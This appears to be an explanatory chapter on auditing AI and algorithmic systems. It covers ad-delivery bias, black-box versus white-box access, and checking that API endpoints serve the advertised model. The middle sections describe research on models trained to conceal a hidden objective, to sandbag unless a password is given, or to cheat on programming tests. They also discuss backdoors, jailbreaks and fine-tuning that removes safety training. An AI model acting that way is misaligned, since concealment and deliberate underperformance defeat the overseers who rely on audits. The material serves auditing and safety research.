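Auditors can run controlled comparisons on real users by buying advertisements. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reported that Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements was skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser chose neutral targeting.

Platforms could reply that they were sending job advertisements to the people best qualified for the work, which US law may allow. Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test this defence. One pair of advertisements was for delivery jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are mostly men, and Instacart, a grocery service whose drivers are mostly women. The two jobs require similar qualifications, so qualifications should not affect who sees which advertisement.

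The researchers ran the paired advertisements at the same time and aimed them at similar audiences. If more men than women were online that evening, or rival advertisers were paying more to reach women, both advertisements would be affected, so the comparison isolated the platform's own choices about delivery. On Facebook, they found a statistically significant gender skew that differences in qualifications could not justify. They found none on LinkedIn, but they could have missed a small skew, and LinkedIn's reports to advertisers did not break down the audience by gender.

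Outsiders can also test a remedy this way. In 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to make the audience for each housing advertisement more like the population eligible to see it. If that population is half men and half women and an advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the "variance" is 10%, meaning that a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

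The settlement counts views, not people, so Meta could meet its target by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few men. The auditors noticed this because they measured both the official figure and how many different people their advertisements reached. The experiment required only an advertising account and money.

### Personalised, random and frequently updated systems

For many systems, the answer depends on who is asking and when, as well as on the input, and may also vary by chance. The notation *f*(*x*) omits this because it suggests one fixed answer to each input. Auditors who ignore these differences can mistake ordinary variation for bias.

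A personalised recommender's response depends on the user's history, and no auditor can try every history. Each test also adds to the history of the account that runs it. If a sock puppet account searches for nursing jobs and then for engineering jobs, the first search may affect the second set of results. Auditors therefore need a fresh account for each test or a way to erase the history. But a fresh account shows how the platform treats new users, who may be a small minority. A company may also recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently.

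Random variation in a model's answers can look like bias. Suppose a model accepts a borderline résumé half the time. An auditor who submits that résumé twice, with the same name on both copies, will get two different answers half the time. A single pair with different answers is therefore weak evidence of bias. Auditors should submit some identical pairs to measure this background variation, and check whether split decisions on pairs with different names consistently favour one group.

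Comparing many groups makes the problem worse. Alexander and colleagues simulated 20 people in each of six racial groups and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing an option. If all 120 had chosen by coin toss, that gap would still have averaged about 28 percentage points, so they compared each observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce.

A language model's *temperature* controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and many auditors set it to zero to reduce the randomness. Gao and colleagues treat the resulting answers as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that they aren't always. Two of the services in their study added randomness that the researchers could not control. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't change the temperature, so an auditor who wants to know what they experience should keep the normal setting and repeat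 each query.

An update during an audit can spoil the comparison. If an auditor submits all the men's résumés on Monday and all the women's on Friday, an update on Wednesday could produce a difference that has nothing to do with sex. Alternating between men and women, or submitting the résumés in random order, spreads the effect across both groups. Some developers let customers request a particular version of a model, which solves the problem during the audit, but the finding may not apply to the next version. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the gap was 2.1 points in favour of white names for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.6 points in favour of Black names for GPT-4o-mini, and almost zero for GPT-5.4-mini.

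Each time an auditor repeats an audit, there is another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests a fair system every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%. Reducing the risk to 0.4% per test lowers the yearly figure to about 5%. The stricter test will miss more real problems unless the auditor collects a larger sample each month, which a platform's query limits may prevent.

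## What input-output testing cannot establish

With enough queries, an outsider can estimate how often a hiring tool rejects women or a facial recognition service misreads darker-skinned faces. Queries are much less useful for finding a failure that almost never occurs, or for explaining any failure. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur call it the minimum for a meaningful one. These positions are compatible because only some audit questions require more than outputs to answer.

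### Rare failures and hidden causes

Suppose a system fails on one input in 100,000. An auditor who submits 500 random inputs has a 0.5% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance. Random testing has practically no chance of finding a *backdoor*, a secret trigger such as an odd string of characters that makes a model misbehave. Casper and colleagues list backdoors and *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, among the failures that typical test sets miss.

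Auditors can search for likely failures instead of sampling at random, but then the results depend on what they think to try. People tend to write prompts in ordinary language, but some prompts that defeat safeguards look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

Input-output testing also cannot show which part of a product produced a response. A chatbot may consist of a language model plus filters that screen questions and answers. If it refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the question or answer. This matters if someone could obtain the model without its filters.

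Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Asking a language model to explain its decision is unreliable, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the decision. A developer who knows only which inputs failed can train the model on those examples, but Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying flaw in place.

### What deeper access adds

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate *gradients*, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to move towards a failure instead of guessing. This works especially well on images. Text is harder, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but an auditor can alter the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves well, the auditor has better evidence that it will also behave well on untested inputs.

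An auditor who can *fine-tune* a model (train it further on new examples) can also look for abilities that the developers suppressed but did not remove. Researchers have almost entirely undone language models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. This is a serious risk if the developer plans to publish the model's weights or let customers fine-tune it.

Outsiders can get some of these advantages too. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. But this works only when the two models share a weakness.

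White-box access also allows *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, represent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. Queries can only supply examples. With access to the activations, the auditor could check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics, and if they don't, the model is probably not responding to it. In practice, the auditor would seldom find no trace, because a capable model will almost certainly register that a user has mentioned being conservative. Finding a trace does not by itself show that the model uses it.

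Outside-the-box access helps most with questions about how developers built a system. Researchers who examined widely used training data sets found sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Querying a model trained on those data sets would have been a poor way to find it. A developer's own test results also help auditors avoid repeating work and choose tests the developer left out.

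### When outputs are the better evidence

Internal evidence can also mislead when it covers how a model was built but not the trained model itself. Cen and Alur point out that developers can use the same training data to produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and reliability. Models with the same training procedure or architecture can also behave differently. An auditor who finds few women in a hiring tool's training data has reason to suspect bias, but the developers may have compensated for the shortage. A tool trained on balanced data can still be biased.

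For some questions, an auditor needs only the system's outputs. New York City's bias audit law, for example, concerns differences in outcomes. If a tool selects 36% of women and 50% of men, inspecting its weights might help explain those rates but would not change them. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access in this case, provided the auditor has a suitable sample of applicants.

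A black-box test doesn't show what the developers intended, which often matters in American law, or whether they followed good practice. It may also give a rejected applicant no grounds for appeal, because a difference in rates between groups doesn't show whether the tool was wrong about that person.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows how much queries can achieve under good conditions. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, others treated a known danger as protective, and the rest made predictions that jumped at an arbitrary cut-off, such as a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing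 only their predictions.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the model with the smallest reversed risk factor. Liu and Yang wrote a script for the same task that found all 24 flaws, but they knew what it had to look for.

The AI auditor also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 that the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. The researchers could not find 15% of the reported problems in the models at all. The planted flaw came first on the list in all but one of the successful runs, but a hospital using such an auditor would still need to check each reported problem.

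Access to the weights of two neural networks barely improved the auditor's descriptions of them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this part of the experiment could not show whether the weights help an auditor find one. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated networks, did find that a language model with a calculator audited equally well with or without the weights.

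These conditions favoured black-box testing. Each model had only 25 inputs, the planted flaws were large, and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report. The affected groups of patients made up 6% to 13% of the training data, so even random queries would have included patients from them. None of these conditions holds for a secret trigger in a language model.

### A model trained to hide its objective

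*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether auditors could find an objective that a language model had learned to conceal. One group of researchers trained the model to exploit known biases in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated it.

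Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability and analysis of training data, but their access differed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

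This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument but does not isolate the effect of access. Only one team lacked the data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, this team had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The researchers could not repeat the game with the same people and different access, because the players now knew the answer.

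AI agents can repeat the auditing game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search of the training data by meaning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so these success rates may overstate their ability.

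Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models and got a result less favourable to white-box access. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

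Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Some had the target continue raw text, others had it write the user's next message, and others supplied the opening words of its answer. No white-box tool did as well overall. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the most effective training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

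Access to internals may still be useful, because the agent often had the right clue and failed to use it. In one case, a white-box tool picked up features related to programming competitions, but the agent did not work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. A more capable investigator might have made the connection. The agent also had no access to training data, which had mattered so much in the 2025 game. And some of the "black-box" tools required control over the raw text sent to the model, which users of a public chatbot don't normally have.

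The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game that separates the effect of auditors' access from that of their skill somewhat better, because the same auditors examined the same models twice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests, which is called *sandbagging*. A red team trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and prepared three harmless models as decoys.

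The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly judged all three decoys to be sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it also improved some of the decoys, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors may also have done better the second time partly because they had more time, not just more access.

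The red team had designed those models to defeat the auditors, and models that don't hide their behaviour are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human auditor working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The case for deeper access is therefore strongest when an auditor suspects concealment, but even extensive access may not settle the question.

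### Barcelona Activa's hiring service

The need to look beyond a system's final results is clearer in an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell founded Eticas, which carried out the audit, and also co-wrote the study of the Latin American child-welfare system. An EU research project funded the audit and limited its scope to fairness.

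The agency's analysts search for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial platform. The process has seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | What the auditors could not see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether anyone checked it for discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to an analyst | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3 | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Which keywords the analyst chose |
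| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | How it matches and ranks people, and whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
| 5 | TalentClue returns a list of profiles | Whom it left out |
| 6 | The analyst picks a shortlist | Why the analyst chose or rejected each person |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | The employer's reasons, and many of the results |

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 93% of the rate for men. That difference would have been significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so there must have been fewer. The test is therefore weak evidence that women and men were hired at equal rates. Galdón-Clavell states that the agency did not systematically collect results after the shortlist, so the hiring figures may be incomplete.

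The shortlists show larger gaps:

| Groups compared | Shortlisting rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women and men, jobs from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
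| Women and men aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% and 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |
| Candidates from other EU countries and Spain | 5.80% and 10.27% | 0.565 |
| Candidates from outside the EU and from Spain | 6.48% and 10.27% | 0.631 |

Analysts also matched women to vacancies with lower pay, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlists. Their share rose in health care, where they were already the majority. Candidates with more education had shortlisting rates 40% to 42% below those of high school graduates, which affected women more because they were a majority in several of the higher education categories.

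People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained none. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell warns that tougher competition could explain the narrowing. But the gap shrank faster than the overall rate, so the women's impact ratio (their shortlisting rate divided by men's) must have risen, from roughly 0.7 to a little under 0.9.

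The finding on non-binary candidates rests on only 285 entries, 10 of them shortlisted. About 34 would have been shortlisted at the men's rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though less so if several entries belong to one person. The agency forwarded none of the non-binary candidates to employers, but this means little because it would have forwarded only one or two at the rate for Spanish candidates.

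Some of the other figures are inconsistent. The audit gives a group size of 242 for candidates from outside the EU and a forwarding rate of 0.077%, but forwarding even one of 242 candidates would give a rate of 0.4%. It also reports that 24.0% of records lack gender, yet counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would account for nearly all 497,000. These percentages may refer to different sets of records. The gaps between men and women in the salary bands are based on much larger groups and are less likely to be mistakes.

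Missing information makes all the gaps hard to interpret. Country of origin is absent from 14.5% of records. The data also include no skills or work experience, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified candidates. They also could not tell how much of any gap came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

Galdón-Clavell presents the results as evidence of what an audit of the model alone would miss, but the results depended on both access and finer analysis of outcomes. The agency's cooperation gave the auditors outside-the-box access, which they needed to obtain the shortlisting records and to learn that nobody logged the analysts' keywords. Through it, they also learned that TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age. Once they had the records, they found the gaps in mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and older age groups by sorting the same outcomes more finely, and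 they found the absence of older people by comparing the records with public labour statistics.

The comparison with a model-only audit is also a little unfair, because employers, not TalentClue, decide whom to hire. An audit of the platform would examine its search results, for example by submitting pairs of fictitious profiles that differed only in sex and seeing which ones a search returned. This would require only black-box access and could show whether the platform itself treated men and women differently. The Barcelona audit used past records instead, so it revealed almost nothing about the software, though it revealed a good deal about the process.

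### The least access for each question

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, but that outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor with a model's weights may still know nothing about the shortlists the model helped to produce. Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, though a developer can offer it through an interface without handing over the weights.

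The table assumes that the auditor is testing the same system that people use.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a website ever break its promise to rank flights by price? | Black-box | One example proves a violation, but finding none does not prove compliance |
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Black-box with representative inputs, or records of past decisions | Does not explain the difference |
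| Does changing only the name change the decision? | Black-box | Covers only the names and cases tested |
| Did the model or a filter block a request? | Grey-box, with separate access to each component | Does not show how either would respond to other requests |
| Does a model retain a dangerous ability after safety training? | Fine-tuning | Failing to restore the ability does not prove it is absent |
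| Does a model have a hidden objective or backdoor? | Black-box if it shows in ordinary use; otherwise white-box access and training data may help | No level of access guarantees an answer |
| Does the training data contain illegal material? | Outside-the-box: the data | Does not show how the model behaves |
| Why did the developers choose this target, and what did they intend? | Outside-the-box: design records and interviews | Records may be incomplete or self-serving |
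| Which stage of a hiring process produces a gap? | Outside-the-box: records from every stage, plus black-box access to the software | Needs data on candidates' qualifications |

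## Checking that the audited system is the one people use

An auditor who tests many well-chosen inputs can still reach the wrong conclusion if the system tested is not the one people use. A platform might give regulators a special interface that treats men and women alike while its public site does not. Researchers call this *fairwashing*. A company that resells access to language models might advertise one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. A mismatch can also be innocent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider may divert requests to another version of a model when the first is overloaded.

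### Why one interface is not enough

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, later revised) studies platforms that give auditors a dedicated query interface. Suppose a hiring platform recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.6, but its audit interface shows a regulator rates of 50% and 40%. That ratio is 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths benchmark. By sending more queries, the regulator would only measure the 0.8 more precisely. If the interface's answers are consistent with each other, they look exactly like those of an honest platform with a fair system.

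An auditor with only this interface provably cannot detect any manipulation that passes the fairness test, no matter how many queries the auditor sends. A platform that alters too few answers still fails the test, so the auditor catches it.

The auditor therefore needs a second source that the platform has not prepared for the audit. The most practical is usually the public version of the service. On a social network, for example, an auditor can request data about a post through the official interface and compare the data with the page users see. Researchers who compared TikTok's official interface with its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections found significant discrepancies.

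When the two sources should match exactly, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat a single discrepancy as proof of manipulation. That seems too strict, since a software fault could also cause a discrepancy, but finding one would at least justify asking the platform for an explanation. The method also assumes that the platform does not recognise auditors on its public site and change what it shows them. Auditors therefore have to look like ordinary users, which is harder if the platform blocks scraping. The researchers want audit rules to guarantee access to public interfaces as well as dedicated ones.

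### Allowing for imperfect matches

An audit interface and the public system often record different things. A hiring platform's audit interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while its public site accepts only a résumé. The auditor can guess the applicant's sex from the first name, but some guesses will be wrong, so the two sources will seem to conflict even if the platform is honest. The auditor has to work out how many mismatches to expect from wrong guesses alone.

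Suppose the auditor matches the sources correctly with probability *p*, and the platform alters a proportion *γ* of its answers. The chance that a cross-check produces a mismatch is:

*γp* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *p*)

The first term covers altered answers that the auditor matches correctly, and the second covers unaltered answers that the auditor matches wrongly. The total number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin.

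Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guess sex from the last letter of a French first name, which is right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks, the calculation goes as follows:

- An honest platform produces a mismatch 5.8% of the time, or about 7 in total.
- If the platform alters 10% of its answers, the chance of a mismatch is 0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058, or 14.6%, which gives about 19 in total.

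The auditor also needs a limit on mismatches that an honest platform would rarely exceed. An honest platform would produce more than 11 mismatches about 7% of the time and more than 12 about 3% of the time. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the auditor should accuse the platform only if it produces more than 12 mismatches.

| Situation | Expected mismatches in 127 cross-checks | Chance of more than 12 |
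|---|---|---|
| Honest platform, 94.2% of matches correct | 7.4 | 3% |
| Platform alters 5% of answers | 13.0 | 54% |
| Platform alters 10% of answers | 18.6 | 94% |
| Honest platform, but only 90% of matches correct | 12.7 | 51% |

The last row shows why the auditor needs a reliable estimate of the matching accuracy. An auditor who assumed 94.2% when the true figure was 90% would accuse about half of honest platforms. The estimate should come from an outside source, such as a census, because a platform that supplied it could understate the accuracy and pass off altered answers as matching errors.

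The researchers tested the method on UCI Adult, a public data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their model gave women a positive prediction at 0.24 times the rate for men. The simulated platform then changed 32% of the women's negative answers and no others, which was enough to pass the four-fifths benchmark. The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time using 750 queries, 127 of them for cross-checks. The 32% is not comparable with the percentages in the table because it is a share of the women's negative answers only.

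Detection rates for three other kinds of manipulation ranged from 37% to 80%. About 340 cross-checks raised the rate for the original kind to 100%, but left fewer queries for measuring fairness, which made the fairness measurement much less precise. The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the researchers gave everyone in the data one of 20 common French names. Real applicants have thousands of different names, so the guesses would probably be less accurate.

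The method separately assesses whether a platform is unfair and whether it is manipulating the audit. This is useful because the law may treat discrimination differently from hiding it from a regulator.

### Testing which language model is answering

Customers usually reach a language model through an *endpoint*, an address their software sends requests to. They name a model, pay its advertised price and receive text. Many buy access from resellers or from *gateways*, which offer models from several developers through one account.

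Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues found that the answers usually contained only the model's family name and developer, and that a hidden instruction could change even these details. Questions about a model's size or numerical precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

A better approach is to compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the trusted copy have the same distribution of answers. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from both and rejects the hypothesis if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

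To measure the difference, the test counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or part of a word). If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set. The test therefore calculates:

average similarity within *P* + average similarity within *Q* − 2 × average similarity between *P* and *Q*

A result near zero is consistent with a single model. The auditor can find out how large a result chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the result each time.

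The test had a median *power*, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt. The changes tested included hidden watermarks and *quantization*, storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

Sending the same prompt ten times could reveal that an audit is under way. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by using ordinary prompts and sending each one only once:

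1. The auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model.
2. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to be.
3. The auditor finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the other 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.
4. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

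If the endpoint serves the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local copy's answers, so the ranks follow a uniform distribution. A different model tends to produce tokens to which the local copy assigns low probability, so the ranks cluster towards one end. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks depart from a uniform distribution.

The rank test works well when a provider substitutes an entirely different model but much less well when it substitutes a quantized version. Averaged over all proportions of substituted answers, the test detected 4-bit versions of three models between 39% and 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions, which are more precise, only 5% to 13% of the time, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 5% of honest endpoints. Customers may lose little if a statistical test cannot tell the answers apart, although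 the versions could still differ on rare inputs that the test did not include.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider may also use a substitute for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution" and asks the auditor to detect it, estimate the proportion of requests affected and identify the substitute. If the substitute answers 10% of 200 requests, the other 180 answers are genuine, so any average over all 200 changes little.

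Differences in settings make dilution harder to detect. An honest provider may change the model's output by choosing a different temperature, penalising repeated words or adding a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the customer may not see. Even trivial differences can mislead a test. When Zhu and colleagues audited a live endpoint for a Mistral model, the earlier similarity test flagged it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

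The auditor therefore needs a broader null hypothesis, that the advertised model produced the answers under some legitimate combination of settings. This reduces false alarms but makes real substitution harder to detect, because the test has to tolerate more variation. Two papers from October 2026 address this problem differently.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, rely on the fact that a change of settings affects all the answers, while a substitute produces a few odd ones. The auditor runs a local copy of the model and calculates how surprising each of the endpoint's answers is:

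*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A token's surprise is higher when the model considers it less likely. The auditor adjusts the temperature of the local copy until the *z* scores average about zero, which removes much of the effect of the provider's settings. The auditor then counts the odd answers, which are those with a score above 3. To decide how many odd answers to allow, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and based the limit on the combination that produced the most. In one of their tests, the auditor would flag an endpoint with more than 7 odd answers out of 200.

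The researchers tested this on 26 endpoints they had classified as honest, and the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They also made artificial mixtures in which a substitute supplied 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, and in one of them the test almost never detected it. The two older tests had no power against 10% substitution when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of settings.

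The method still depends on the auditor knowing which settings to allow for. When the researchers left out penalties for repeated words, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. It also flagged one provider in at least 79% of audits for adding a system prompt, even though the provider's documentation disclosed this.

This method requires a copy of the model's weights, so it does not work for models such as Claude or GPT-6. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only text from the developer's official endpoint for comparison. The auditor asks a model to pick at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models favour different options. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares how often each option comes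 up at the audited endpoint and the official one. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with cost estimates. Collecting the official answers costs up to another $0.96, but the auditor can reuse them.

These frequencies also allow an estimate of the proportion of substituted answers. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 60% of the time, a cheaper model picks it 10% of the time, and the suspect endpoint picks it 50% of the time. If the cheaper model answers a proportion *π* of the requests:

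0.6(1 − *π*) + 0.1*π* = 0.5

This gives *π* = 0.2, so the cheaper model answers a fifth of the requests. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and under two points with 500. These simulations reused stored answers, and a live provider may not divert requests at a constant rate.

This test can also fail an endpoint that serves the right model under altered settings. In audits by Miao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time when the changes to settings were minor. DeepSeek Flash passed no more than 1% of the time when the endpoint added instructions about how to answer, such as to answer directly. A failed test is therefore good evidence that customers are getting something different from the official service, but much weaker evidence that the model is different.

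### How common mismatches are

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from those weights more than an entirely different language model would have. The test could not show whether the cause was quantization, a software fault or something else.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models without disclosing where they get it, often in countries where the developers do not sell. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones. They used *fingerprinting*, which sends selected questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised,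 and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly.

Random error cannot explain 11 failures. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, so it should have flagged about one of 24. But the trial covered only three advertised models, and the researchers ran the endpoints themselves, so unfamiliar settings may cause more false flags than the trial found. Two of the 11 also matched a larger model than the customer had requested, GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller would not save money that way, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the reseller had some other reason. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it or show what the operator intended.

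An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test and still behave very differently from the official service. When the researchers requested Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers appeared to serve the right model. Yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 84% through Google's endpoint and about 37% through each reseller. Under one attack on its safeguards, it scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's endpoint and about 0.67 through the resellers, so an auditor who tested it through a reseller would have underestimated this risk.

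Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways. They trained software to recognise models from their answers to 55 questions in mathematics, science, geography and recent events. It recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from OpenAI's own endpoint. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below 75% for four of them. Two of the ten gateways charged more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied, one by 8% and the other by 63%. Answers from some gateways also seemed to miss information from earlier in long conversations, perhaps because the gateways had cut the text short.

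None of these figures gives the rate for the whole market. The researchers chose which services to test, used different methods and in most cases tested at only one point in time. But each study found some endpoints that closely matched the official service and others that did not, so a customer has good reason to check a particular endpoint.

### Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

A provider that cooperates can offer stronger evidence with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. It then supplies a proof with the answer, and the customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

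The main drawback of such proofs is the computing power they need, which Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large language models. But a provider might not have to prove every answer. If a customer could demand proofs for randomly chosen requests after receiving the answers, 29 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that had used a substitute model for 10% of requests.

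*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes audits that use verifiable computation, which could also detect a kind of overcharging that comparing outputs cannot reveal. Providers usually charge by the token. Customers can count the tokens they receive but not those a model uses for hidden reasoning, so a provider could inflate the count without changing the answer.

The other option is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that its owner should not be able to tamper with. The hardware produces a signed statement, or *attestation*, that gives the *hashes* of the code and weights it has loaded. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The customer compares these hashes with published ones. This requires much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the provider needs suitable hardware, someone has to publish the right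 hashes, and customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

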